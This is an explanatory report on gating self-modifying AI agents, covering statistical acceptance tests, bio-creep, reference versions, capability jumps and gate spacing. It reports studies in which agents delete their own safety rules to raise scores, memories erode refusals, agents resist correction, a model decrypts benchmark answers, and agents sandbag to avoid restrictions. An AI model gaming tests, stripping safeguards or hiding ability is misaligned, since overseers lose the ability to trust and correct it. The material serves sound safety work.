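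Strict gates may not raise the final score. Hu and Tang tried a gate calibrated in roughly this way on runs that reused 16 tasks, and it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, a difference small enough to be chance. A conventional significance test scored 7 to 12 points lower than greedy acceptance on question classification. One possible reason is that an incumbent with a lucky score on reused tasks is already hard to beat, which makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Enlarging the test set from 16 to 256 tasks added 6 to 10 points on question classification but didn't reliably help with the mathematics problems. For a company that cares only about average performance, more test tasks may be more useful than a more elaborate gate. The case for strict gates is stronger when a single bad version can do damage.

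The theory also has a gap that more data won't close. An accepted edit changes the agent's later behaviour, and therefore the conditions in which the company judges the next edit. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) requires stronger evidence when the incumbent's results drift over time. Sengupta says that nobody has proved the combined method safe, although its statistical parts are well established.

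### A better score is not a safety certificate

All of these tests can show that a candidate scores higher on the chosen tasks, but not that it is safe. An average can also hide a failure, as it can at a promotion gate. Hamm and Zhang had a language model edit prompts for several kinds of reasoning problem. In 13 of 30 runs without a separate check on each kind, performance on one kind fell badly at some point while the average rose. The loss never appeared in the final version, so a check at the end would have missed it. With a fixed performance floor for each kind, no such drop occurred in any of 30 runs.

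Statistical tests can help an agent remove its own safeguards. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) simulates an operations service in which an agent clears out old files. Some tickets contain a trap that would lead the agent to delete files still in use. Four written rules protect against this, including one to ask the owner before deleting anything. Following the rules takes time, and when the agent had only three steps per ticket, it solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four rules and 100% without them. Deleting a rule therefore really did improve the score, and a gate that tests for real improvements accepted the deletion.

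More careful testing made this worse. So and colleagues gave the agent an extra step and set the ask-the-owner rule to lower ticket success by 15 percentage points. A significance gate left all six agents protected with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost their protection with 40, because the larger test could detect the benefit of deleting the rule. The gate worked correctly, but its score left out the harm that the rule prevented.

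Adding harm to the score only partly solves the problem. When several safeguards overlap, removing one causes no visible harm as long as another still works. In a different environment, where agents could misuse other people's passwords, a gate that checked for harm on every trap task in its test still accepted three deletions in a row. The resulting harness looked safe with its original model, but when So and colleagues ran it with a weaker model, the agent misused passwords in 57.5% of runs.

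The company should therefore not let the coding agent trade safety rules for a higher score. In the three-step version of the file-clearing service, So and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. One gate accepted a change only if the agent remained safe after any single safeguard was removed. It kept all six agents protected but lowered ticket success by 35 percentage points. Making only the ask-the-owner rule uneditable also protected all six, and it lowered ticket success by 5 points. This second method depends on someone knowing beforehand which rule matters most.

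## How individually approved changes add up to decline

Many useful edits don't make an agent better at its work. For example, a shorter prompt may only make the coding agent cheaper to run. To accept such edits, a company needs a rule for changes that are "no worse", and the rule needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss on a measure that still counts as no worse. Without a margin, the company could never accept an edit under this rule, because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal.

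Suppose the coding agent resolves 95% of its tickets and the margin is one percentage point. A shorter prompt lowers the rate to 94%, which is within the margin, so the company accepts it. The 94% version becomes the incumbent, and the next edit only has to reach 93%. After twenty approvals the agent could be down to 75%, although every test result was correct. This is called bio-creep, and it can also happen in medicine when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

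Twenty full-point losses in a row are the worst case. If the edits had random effects, gains would offset many of the losses. Decline is more likely when the proposed edits all tend to change the agent in the same direction. For example, an agent that is rewarded for saving computing time will keep finding edits that give up a little accuracy for speed.

Limiting the decline with a smaller margin requires much more testing. If an edit makes no real difference overall but changes the result on one task in ten, the company needs about 6,200 paired tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below one point. To keep the total loss over twenty edits below one point, each edit would need a margin of 0.05 points, and each test would need about 2.5 million tasks. Changing what the company compares the new version with requires less testing.

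### The original or the latest version

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, the biostatisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared rules for automatically approving updates to diagnostic software. They scored the software on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points on either measure and gained on at least one.

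Two simple policies for approving updates are "Baseline", which compares each update with the original version, and "Reset", which compares it with the latest approved version. Both test at the 5% significance level, and neither adjusts for the number of earlier tests.

The other two gates limit errors over the whole series of updates. They compare each update with the previously approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. Because an update must pass every comparison, adding comparisons doesn't give a bad one more chances to be approved. BAC (Bad Approval Count) keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to at most 0.2. BABR (Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios) limits bad approvals relative to the number of real improvements, so it can use more of its error budget after the software has clearly improved.

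Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the proposals got steadily worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated, so every two updates lowered both. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improvement. The table shows the final specificity, and the final sensitivity was within half a point of it.

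| Policy | Compares an update with | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Reset | Latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| BAC | All approved versions | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Approved versions and benchmarks | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Under steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost seven points. Baseline did well there but badly in the second simulation, where it approved about 42 updates and lost much of the software's earlier gains. Once the software is far better than the original, a much worse update can still beat the original easily. Comparing each update with every approved version avoids both failures because, if the tests are right, a new version can never fall more than one margin below the best version so far.

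Error control delayed improvement. When every proposal was a large improvement, all the policies that allowed updates finished at about 80% specificity, but average specificity over the whole run was 75.7% under BABR and 77.0% under Reset. The paper's text mentions a four-point gap between the final versions under these two policies, but its results table doesn't show this gap.

The protection also depends on stable conditions. In another simulation, the proposals were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, like an edit to the coding agent that only helps with December's tickets. BAC approved some of them at the wrong moment and ended at 63%, compared with 77% for software that never changed.

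*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem with a policy that learns how readily to approve updates. The policy runs strategies ranging from cautious to optimistic side by side and gives more weight to those that have worked well recently. The software may also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If conditions change by no more than a set amount between rounds, the average loss can't exceed that fixed loss plus a margin. For the coding agent, declining could mean passing a ticket to a person. If a wrong fix counts as a loss of 1, a handover counts as 0.10, and the margin is 0.02, this bound keeps the average loss per ticket at or below 0.12, however poor the agent's edits are.

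In simulations and on real data, Feng's policy learned to decline more often when performance kept dropping and to approve quickly when conditions were stable. But it needs correct answers for a fresh sample of cases in every round, and some of the coding agent's mistakes may take weeks to discover.

### A fixed reference and a bridge to the next one

Comparing each edit with every approved version becomes impractical for an agent with 500 approved edits. Evidence-Governed Evolution, the procedure that Lonkar proposes for approving self-modifications, needs only two comparisons. The company tests for improvement against the current version, so the agent has to keep getting better at something. It tests protected abilities, such as keeping customer data intact, against a reference version that stays the same from one approval to the next. If the reference version scores 95% and a drop of one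 point is allowed, the minimum score is 94% after both one approval and twenty.

The reference can't last forever. The supplier may retire the underlying model, or the company's products may change so much that the old version can't run on them. Lonkar therefore requires a bridging test, which compares the proposed new reference with the old one on the same measure and the same kind of tasks. The test has its own tolerance and uses up part of the error budget. The total loss since the first reference is then at most

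ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

where ε is the margin for ordinary edits and each ρ is the tolerance of one bridging test. The bound follows from adding up the permitted losses between successive references and the last permitted loss between the latest reference and the current agent. With a margin of one point and four reference changes at half a point each, an agent that started at 95% can't fall below 92%. Bio-creep is still possible, but only when the reference changes, and the company can see its size in advance.

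However, a fixed reference has the same weakness as Baseline. If a protected ability rises from 95% to 99%, later edits can lower it to 94% without failing a test. The company can prevent this by making the 99% version the new reference once it passes the bridging test.

The bound is a mathematical result. Lonkar's only experiment, a simulation, tested a correction for automatic scorers that overrate new versions, not the chain of references. With a scorer that overrated every candidate's gain by 25 points, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs, while a gate with the correction accepted no harmful changes. When the error was estimated at only 5 points from the sample used for the correction, the corrected gate accepted a harmful change in every run.

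The procedure also needs a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, a candidate that beats the required threshold by ten points needs about 85,000 scored results per measure at the first test, and 232,000 by the hundredth. These figures are conservative, and a better statistical test could reduce them. Even so, a company with twenty edits a day would do better to combine each day's accepted edits into one version and test it against the reference overnight.

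### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

Testing the combined version can also reveal edits that are safe separately but dangerous together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gives a simple example. An agent's rules let members of a certain group use any bank account in the agent's memory. At first, Bob isn't in the group and the memory holds no accounts. Adding Bob to the group or storing an account is harmless on its own, but making both edits lets Bob use the account.

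To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues let existing self-improvement methods edit the memory, prompts, skills and tools of an agent built on Qwen3-32B. Nobody designed the edits to cause harm. They then tested pairs of edits that were each safe and useful alone, and found 43 pairs that were unsafe together: 22 of 157 on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another, and 19 of 1,243 on the third. In 18 other cases, three edits were unsafe together although every pair was safe. The rates vary too much to predict how often another agent would fail this way, but a gate that judges one edit at a time can't detect any of these failures.

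Testing all the combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If an agent has 20 items in each of three parts of its harness, there are 1,200 pairs and 8,000 triples that span different parts, and each new item adds 440 more combinations. Retesting the whole harness after each edit takes less work, but it only detects a bad combination if a test task triggers it. On the first benchmark, a method of this kind left 6 of the 22 failures in place.

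Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of the items that could interact. When an agent is about to act on a mapped combination, a checker examines the action first. With this check, 2 of the 22 failures remained and each task took about 33 seconds longer. Checking every action left one failure and added 104 seconds per task. For the coding agent, a monitor of this kind would be most useful on actions that staff can't undo.

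### Safety that erodes with experience

An agent's memory can make it less safe even if no single entry is one a reviewer would reject. Shao and colleagues found that their coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it learned from its own work, and they call such unintended harmful change "misevolution". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models on three benchmarks. The agents carried out more harmful requests in all 21 comparisons after gathering experience only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful web-browsing requests, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

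A longer prompt can also make a model behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% when it had built up memories while working. The content of the memories must therefore explain most of the rise. The memories record how to get things done and seem to make the agent more inclined to act. Retrieving more of them made the problem worse. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents also refused harmless requests. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more robust.

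Changes in workflow can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues let an optimiser improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds. The resulting workflow, in which the agent wrote three solutions and chose among them, looked harmless, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This was partly because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

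Models that trained themselves became less safe gradually over 200 steps, but a customer service agent with a growing memory was stable for dozens of rounds and then suddenly became unsafe at round 60, after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That result comes from one agent and ten test questions, but it suggests that a monthly safety test could miss a collapse for weeks.

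The remedies Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. After the agent had learned from its own work, they told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after self-training raised another model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, but didn't restore it to its original level.

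The company should therefore treat refusal of harmful requests as a protected ability and test it against the fixed reference, even when nobody has proposed an edit. Two hundred harmful requests would be enough to notice a large drop. If the refusal rate fell from 99% to 90%, for example, the agent would comply with about 20 of them instead of about two.

### Edits that enlarge what the agent can learn

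As an agent changes, its test scores can also stop predicting how well it will do on new cases. Learning theory guarantees that a learner with enough examples will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule available to it, but only if the set of available rules isn't too flexible. The usual measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, yes-or-no rules based on a polynomial of degree 49 can fit any labels on 50 points along a line, even random ones, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the rule will label the next one correctly.

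In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a learner that can raise its own degree whenever doing so improves its score. Each step looks like progress, but after enough steps the learner can fit anything. They prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the whole set of rules the agent could reach through its own edits has a fixed limit on its capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many simple sets of rules can together be very flexible.

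Their Two-Gate rule accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

1. The measured error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new version stays within a family of limited capacity, which the company fixed before seeing the validation data.

Here ε is the largest measurement error for any member of the family, and τ is the real gain that the company requires. The old version may look worse than it is by ε, and the new one better by ε, so an apparent gain of 2ε could be entirely measurement error. Any excess over 2ε is real, so each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, with high probability, and bio-creep can't occur on that measure. The rule also limits the number of edits. If the agent's error is 10%, the best achievable error is 4% and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most six edits.

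The guarantee is hard to use for agents built on language models. If the model is frozen, the agent is deterministic, and the harness can't exceed 100 kilobytes, the number of possible harnesses is finite, so the capacity is limited. But a standard bound would require nearly three billion test tasks to measure every harness to within one percentage point. The theorem also assumes that the tasks keep coming from the same source, and Wang and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the gate. Capping memory size and the number of tools is still sensible, since it also limits the number of dangerous combinations.

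*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that an agent can keep performing well while it becomes harder to correct. It might edit its own procedures so that a reviewer's comment fixes the ticket at hand but has no effect on later ones. The evidence is a small synthetic study, so it's unclear how often this happens in practice. A company could test for this by giving the current agent and the reference version the same 20 corrections, then counting how often each applies them to new tickets.

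### When a pass expires

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to change an authorised medical device without a new application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the regulator has already reviewed. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for an AI-enabled device describe the planned changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their impact. The previous version of the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. It says the manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria beforehand.

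A significant change that isn't in the plan needs a new submission. A plan can't extend the device to a new intended use, so software authorised to detect strokes can't be changed under one to detect tumours. Changes too minor to need a submission also fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer just documents them. The guidance doesn't apply to the drug in products that combine a device with a drug.

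The law also contains a fixed reference. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier device. According to Innolitics' text, if the earlier device has a plan, the new one must be compared with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. A gradual decline in the earlier device therefore can't lower the standard for the new one.

For the coding agent, the nearest thing to an intended use is its stage. A plan could let the agent change its prompts and workflow within a stage, but only a promotion gate could give it new permissions. The company can't list the edits in advance as a device maker can, because the agent invents them. It can list the parts of the harness that may change and the test each kind of change requires. Lonkar similarly recommends sorting changes into risk tiers before evaluating them. One reasonable version for an agent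 that works on live systems would be:

| What has changed | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Report layout, log format, or anything else that can't affect the agent's actions | Records the change; no new test |
| Prompts, memory or workflow | Tests protected abilities against the fixed reference |
| A new tool that needs no new permissions | Does the same, and tests the tool together with existing tools and memories |
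| The kind of tickets the agent receives | Repeats the tests on a fresh sample of tickets |
| The agent's weights or the underlying model | Returns the agent to the previous stage and repeats the full promotion test |
| Permissions, spending caps or required approvals | Sends the request to the promotion gate |
| Anything not on the list | Treats it like a change of model |

The company should sort changes by the part of the agent they affect rather than by how harmless they look. Almost any reviewer who read Shao and colleagues' three-solution workflow would have approved it. The "no new test" row should therefore be short.

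A pass also needs an end date, because the agent's memory grows and conditions change even when nobody edits anything. Feng and colleagues found that automatic approval can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. An agent that changes twenty times a day needs full reviews much more often. No study supports a particular interval, but a company could start with a full test every three months, a weekly test of protected abilities, and an extra test whenever the memory has grown by a tenth.

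When a pass expires, the coding agent can keep working by returning to the third stage, where a person reviews its work before it takes effect, until the current version has passed. If the reviewers don't have time, the company can restore the last version that passed, along with its old memory, as long as the tickets haven't changed much since then.

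## Sudden jumps in capability and the spacing of gates

A full test every three months protects a company only if its agent can't go from harmless to dangerous in less time than that. This depends on how fast the agent's abilities grow and whether they grow steadily or in jumps.

Physicists call an abrupt change of behaviour at a particular point a phase transition. Water, for example, is still liquid at 99 °C but boils at 100 °C. Similarly, an agent could suddenly become able to break into a payment system as the computing power spent on its training or the number of tools in its harness increases. If this happens between two gates, the first test will find almost no sign of the ability, though it will be fully developed by the second. By then, the agent will have worked for weeks under permissions that the company chose for a weaker agent.

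### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea from physics to computer science, they called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of multi-step reasoning, where models perform at chance level up to a certain scale and then do far better.

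Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the mechanism. Suppose a model's underlying skill z grows smoothly with its scale s:

z = a log s + b

If the benchmark records a success only when z exceeds a threshold, the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 as z crosses it, even though nothing in the model changed abruptly.

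Long tasks have much the same effect. If an agent must get 50 steps right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 21.8% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

Between 90% and 99%, accuracy per step rises by a tenth and success on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold.

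The jump still matters for a gate if the harm depends on finishing the task. If stealing from a payment system takes 50 correct steps, an agent that fails on the 49th has stolen nothing, so the danger follows the right-hand column. The danger can also arrive earlier than the table suggests, because an agent with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

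The accuracy per step in the left-hand column gives better warning of the danger. At 90% accuracy per step, a test of 20 full attempts would produce no successes about nine times out of ten. But even if each attempt ended at the first mistake, the same test would include roughly 200 steps, enough to estimate accuracy per step to within about four percentage points. The company could then work out how close the agent was to the steep part of the curve.

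Later research supports parts of both positions. Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts, they found that abilities appeared when the loss reached a tipping point, which remained under continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a reanalysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones that found no sharp transition on any of them. Each benchmark pools many different questions, though, which could hide a jump in a single skill.

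The same survey covers work that may reconcile the two sides. When researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds, some runs acquire an ability and others don't, with few in between, but the chance of acquiring it rises smoothly with scale. A test of one model is therefore weak evidence about another trained in the same way, so the company has to test the model it will use.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also discusses a different explanation from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent new abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, an agent could gain such an ability without any training by writing better examples into its own prompt.

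### Jumps with no new training

Self-modification can produce a jump by removing a single obstacle. Suppose an agent gets each of 49 of the 50 steps right 99.9% of the time but succeeds on the other only 1% of the time, say because it can't read a certain file format. It then completes about 1% of tasks. If it writes itself a file reader that works as reliably as everything else, its success rate rises to 95%. Average accuracy per step would have been misleading before the change, because it was already about 98%, which in the table corresponds to a success rate of 36% rather than 1%. The company therefore has to measure the steps separately.

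A general-purpose tool can have a similar effect. If an agent gets 90% of steps right, adding a checker that catches nine in ten of its mistakes and makes it try again raises its accuracy per step to about 99%.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system in which improved coding agents modify themselves and executable tests evaluate each candidate. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2025 that its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of self-editing. The underlying model stayed frozen, and the gains came from changes to the harness, such as better tools for viewing and editing files.

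The score rose in many small steps, so this wasn't a phase transition, but it would look like one to a company that tests once a quarter. At twenty a day, the coding agent would get through 80 proposals in four days. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a crude harness, and an agent with a well-designed one probably has less to gain.

### How far apart the gates can be

The basic rule is that the agent must not be able to reach a dangerous level of ability before the next gate. Let h be its measured ability, D the dangerous level, and G the largest factor by which ability could grow before the next gate. Tests can understate ability, so let m be the factor by which the true value might exceed the measured one. The gates are close enough together if

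m × h × G < D

The rule works whether the company spaces its gates by time, computing power or number of edits, as long as it can put a limit on G. If ability doubles every d days, then G after t days is 2^(t/d), and solving for t gives

t < d × log₂(D / (m × h))

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons currently double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(90/110), or about 1.8, in the 90 days between quarterly reviews.

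A company could start by setting the margin m to 2.3, because ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by that factor. A quarterly review then has to allow for a total factor of about four. If the agent's measured horizon is 27 hours, quarterly reviews are frequent enough only if the agent would not be dangerous at horizons below about 110 hours.

Suppose the company decides that an agent with a 100-hour horizon could do serious harm. The formula allows 207 days between gates without a margin, but only 75 with m = 2.3. If running the test and installing the safeguards takes three weeks, the next test has to start within 54 days. The margin shortens the interval this much because each doubling of m subtracts one full doubling time.

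Even 2.3 may be too small, because it covers only errors in timing people. The testers may also have given the agent a poor harness or too little computing power, or the agent may have been sandbagging. The company can check for the first two problems by giving a separate team two weeks to get the best score it can from the same model. If the measured horizon rises by half, the original test understated ability by a factor of at least 1.5. An exercise like this can't put an upper limit on how much ability the agent hides by sandbagging.

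The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If it halved, the 75 days would shrink to 38, leaving 17 after the three weeks of preparation. Whether the doubling time shrinks depends partly on whether each improvement to the agent also improves the procedure that produces the improvements. Luo and colleagues distinguish this recursive case from continued improvement under a fixed procedure. Recursive improvement could shorten the doubling time with every round.

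Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor isn't equally hard from every starting point, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The formula would therefore allow too much time for a weak agent that would become dangerous at a time horizon below 30 minutes.

If an ability can appear suddenly, nobody can put a limit on G, and no interval between gates is short enough. The company then has to restrict what can change between gates, for example by freezing the model and the list of tools, and cap the damage with spending limits that the agent cannot edit.

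### What should trigger the next gate

A company can hold a gate on a fixed date or after a set amount of change. Each trigger misses something.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Simple and hard to manipulate | Too slow if progress speeds up |
| Computing power | Known before training starts | Misses gains from prompts and tools |
| Measured progress | Follows the ability that matters | Depends on noisy tests that may understate it |
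| Number of self-modifications | Catches a burst of edits | Counts a spelling correction the same as a new tool |

AI companies first spaced their evaluations mainly by growth in computing power. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for new evaluations with every doubling of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for them at every fourfold increase, with a further check every three months for progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed to have them at every sixfold increase, also with a three-month check.

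OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in its 2025 revision and instead listed the kinds of system that need testing, such as new frontier models and agents. Anthropic moved to risk reports every three to six months in February 2026. Its July 2026 policy also includes the measured-progress threshold of a twofold speed-up. None of these policies counts self-modifications. Ginns and colleagues propose using the creation or promotion of a successor as the trigger.

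The company with the coding agent would do best to combine several triggers and test at whichever comes first. The triggers could be 50 days, 40 accepted edits, a 50% rise in the measured horizon, or any change of model. The 50 days follow from the calculation above. The 40 edits are a guess, set at half the number of rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run. The agent could get around that limit by bundling many changes into one edit, so the company should also count changed components. These tests would measure ability and would not replace the 30,000-task test for promotion.

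### Detecting a change of pace at Anthropic

Any calendar interval between gates depends on the pace of progress, so the company needs to notice when that pace changes. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how hard this is, even with unusual access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from internal records and interviews between August 12 and October 29 and did not try the unreleased models itself.

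The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but not unanimously.

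It can be hard to tell a single jump in capability from a lasting change of pace. After a single jump, a company should retest at once and can then return to its old schedule, whereas a lasting change means it has to shorten every interval between tests. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued as before. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and adding recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outside body that saw only released products would have had weaker evidence and received it later.

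The cause of the acceleration also matters, because progress driven by extra computing power could slow if that power runs out. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck. But the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, and if Anthropic understated its earlier progress, the later rise would look larger than it was. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, looked for a similar change in four measures and found it in three, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth had too little early data for a firm conclusion.

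A change of pace also takes time to confirm. Suppose scores used to rise by one point a month and now rise by two, and individual models typically land three points above or below the trend. After three months, the new trend is only three points above the old one, so a single new model can't show whether the pace has changed. METR published its finding roughly a year after the faster period began. At the current doubling time, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

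Anthropic's reporting shows that it can be hard to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The errors in these estimates are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

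### Whether early warnings are good enough

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes how some physical and biological systems recover more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuate more as they approach certain tipping points. Detecting these changes takes many measurements during a gradual approach. An agent that gains a new tool in one edit makes no gradual approach, and nobody has shown that such signals precede dangerous abilities in AI agents.

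Forecasts designed for language models are more promising. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) finetuned small models on a task they could not yet do and used the results to predict when larger models would do it without finetuning. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times the training compute. That range covers only one interval under Anthropic's original trigger, and the method doesn't cover changes to a harness.

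Forecasts of the overall pace have been wrong in both directions. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate of about two. Naam found the opposite error in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast whose projected task lengths at 80% success were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

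Watching for the wrong thing can also delay a warning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the dangerous ability arrives. For the coding agent, these could include its accuracy on each step of a harmful task and how much help it needs to finish one.

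None of these signals is reliable enough to justify a longer interval between gates. A company can still use them to bring a test forward, since a false alarm only leads to an extra test. If they don't suggest a jump, the company should keep to the schedule.

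## When the agent can see the criteria

Regular tests help only if the scores still track what the company cares about. Scores can stop tracking this once an agent adapts to the criteria, either by accident or because the agent has worked out what a score will lead to.

### Goodhart's law at a gate

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law is usually stated more generally, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

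At a gate, this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the coding agent's score has two ingredients: readiness, which carries over to live work, and a knack for this particular test, which doesn't. For instance, the test tickets may always name the faulty file, while customers rarely do. Each edit changes both ingredients at random, and the gate keeps the edits that raise the total. If the effects on readiness have a standard deviation of r and the effects on the knack have a standard deviation of k, the share of each gained point that is real readiness averages

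r² / (r² + k²)

provided that the two effects are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. If r and k are equal, half the gain is real. If edits change the knack twice as much as they change readiness, only a fifth is, so a 10-point rise on the test brings two points in live work.

More testing of the same kind would expose a lucky score, but it won't expose this problem, because the agent really has become better at tickets that name the faulty file. A statistical gate such as PACE would correctly confirm that improvement. The company would need tickets from another source to find out how little of it had carried over.

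### Selection, leaked answers and deliberate adjustment

Besides selection, a score can misrepresent an agent's readiness because the agent knows the test's content or adjusts its performance to the consequences of the result.

| Cause | What it requires of the agent | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Selection towards the test | Nothing | The score drops on tasks from another source |
| Knowledge of the content | Access to the tasks or answers | The score drops on new tasks of the same kind |
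| Adjustment to the consequences | A belief about what the score will lead to | Behaviour changes with the stated consequences, or in real work |

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. A model can therefore come across them while searching in good faith. Anthropic also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Both situations inflated the score, but the second is also evidence about the model's conduct.

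An agent with a memory can already know some of the answers to a test. The coding agent's promotion test consists mostly of replays of old tickets, and the agent may have notes from solving some of them. If it would normally resolve 90% of tickets but already knows the answers to half of the test, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95%. It is better to use tickets that only people have handled than to delete the notes, because an agent's memory affects its conduct, and without the notes the company would be testing a different agent.

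### Which way the score moves

Selection and leaked answers usually raise scores. An agent that deliberately adjusts its scores raises them when reaching the threshold would grant it more autonomy, and lowers them (sandbagging) when reaching it would trigger restrictions.

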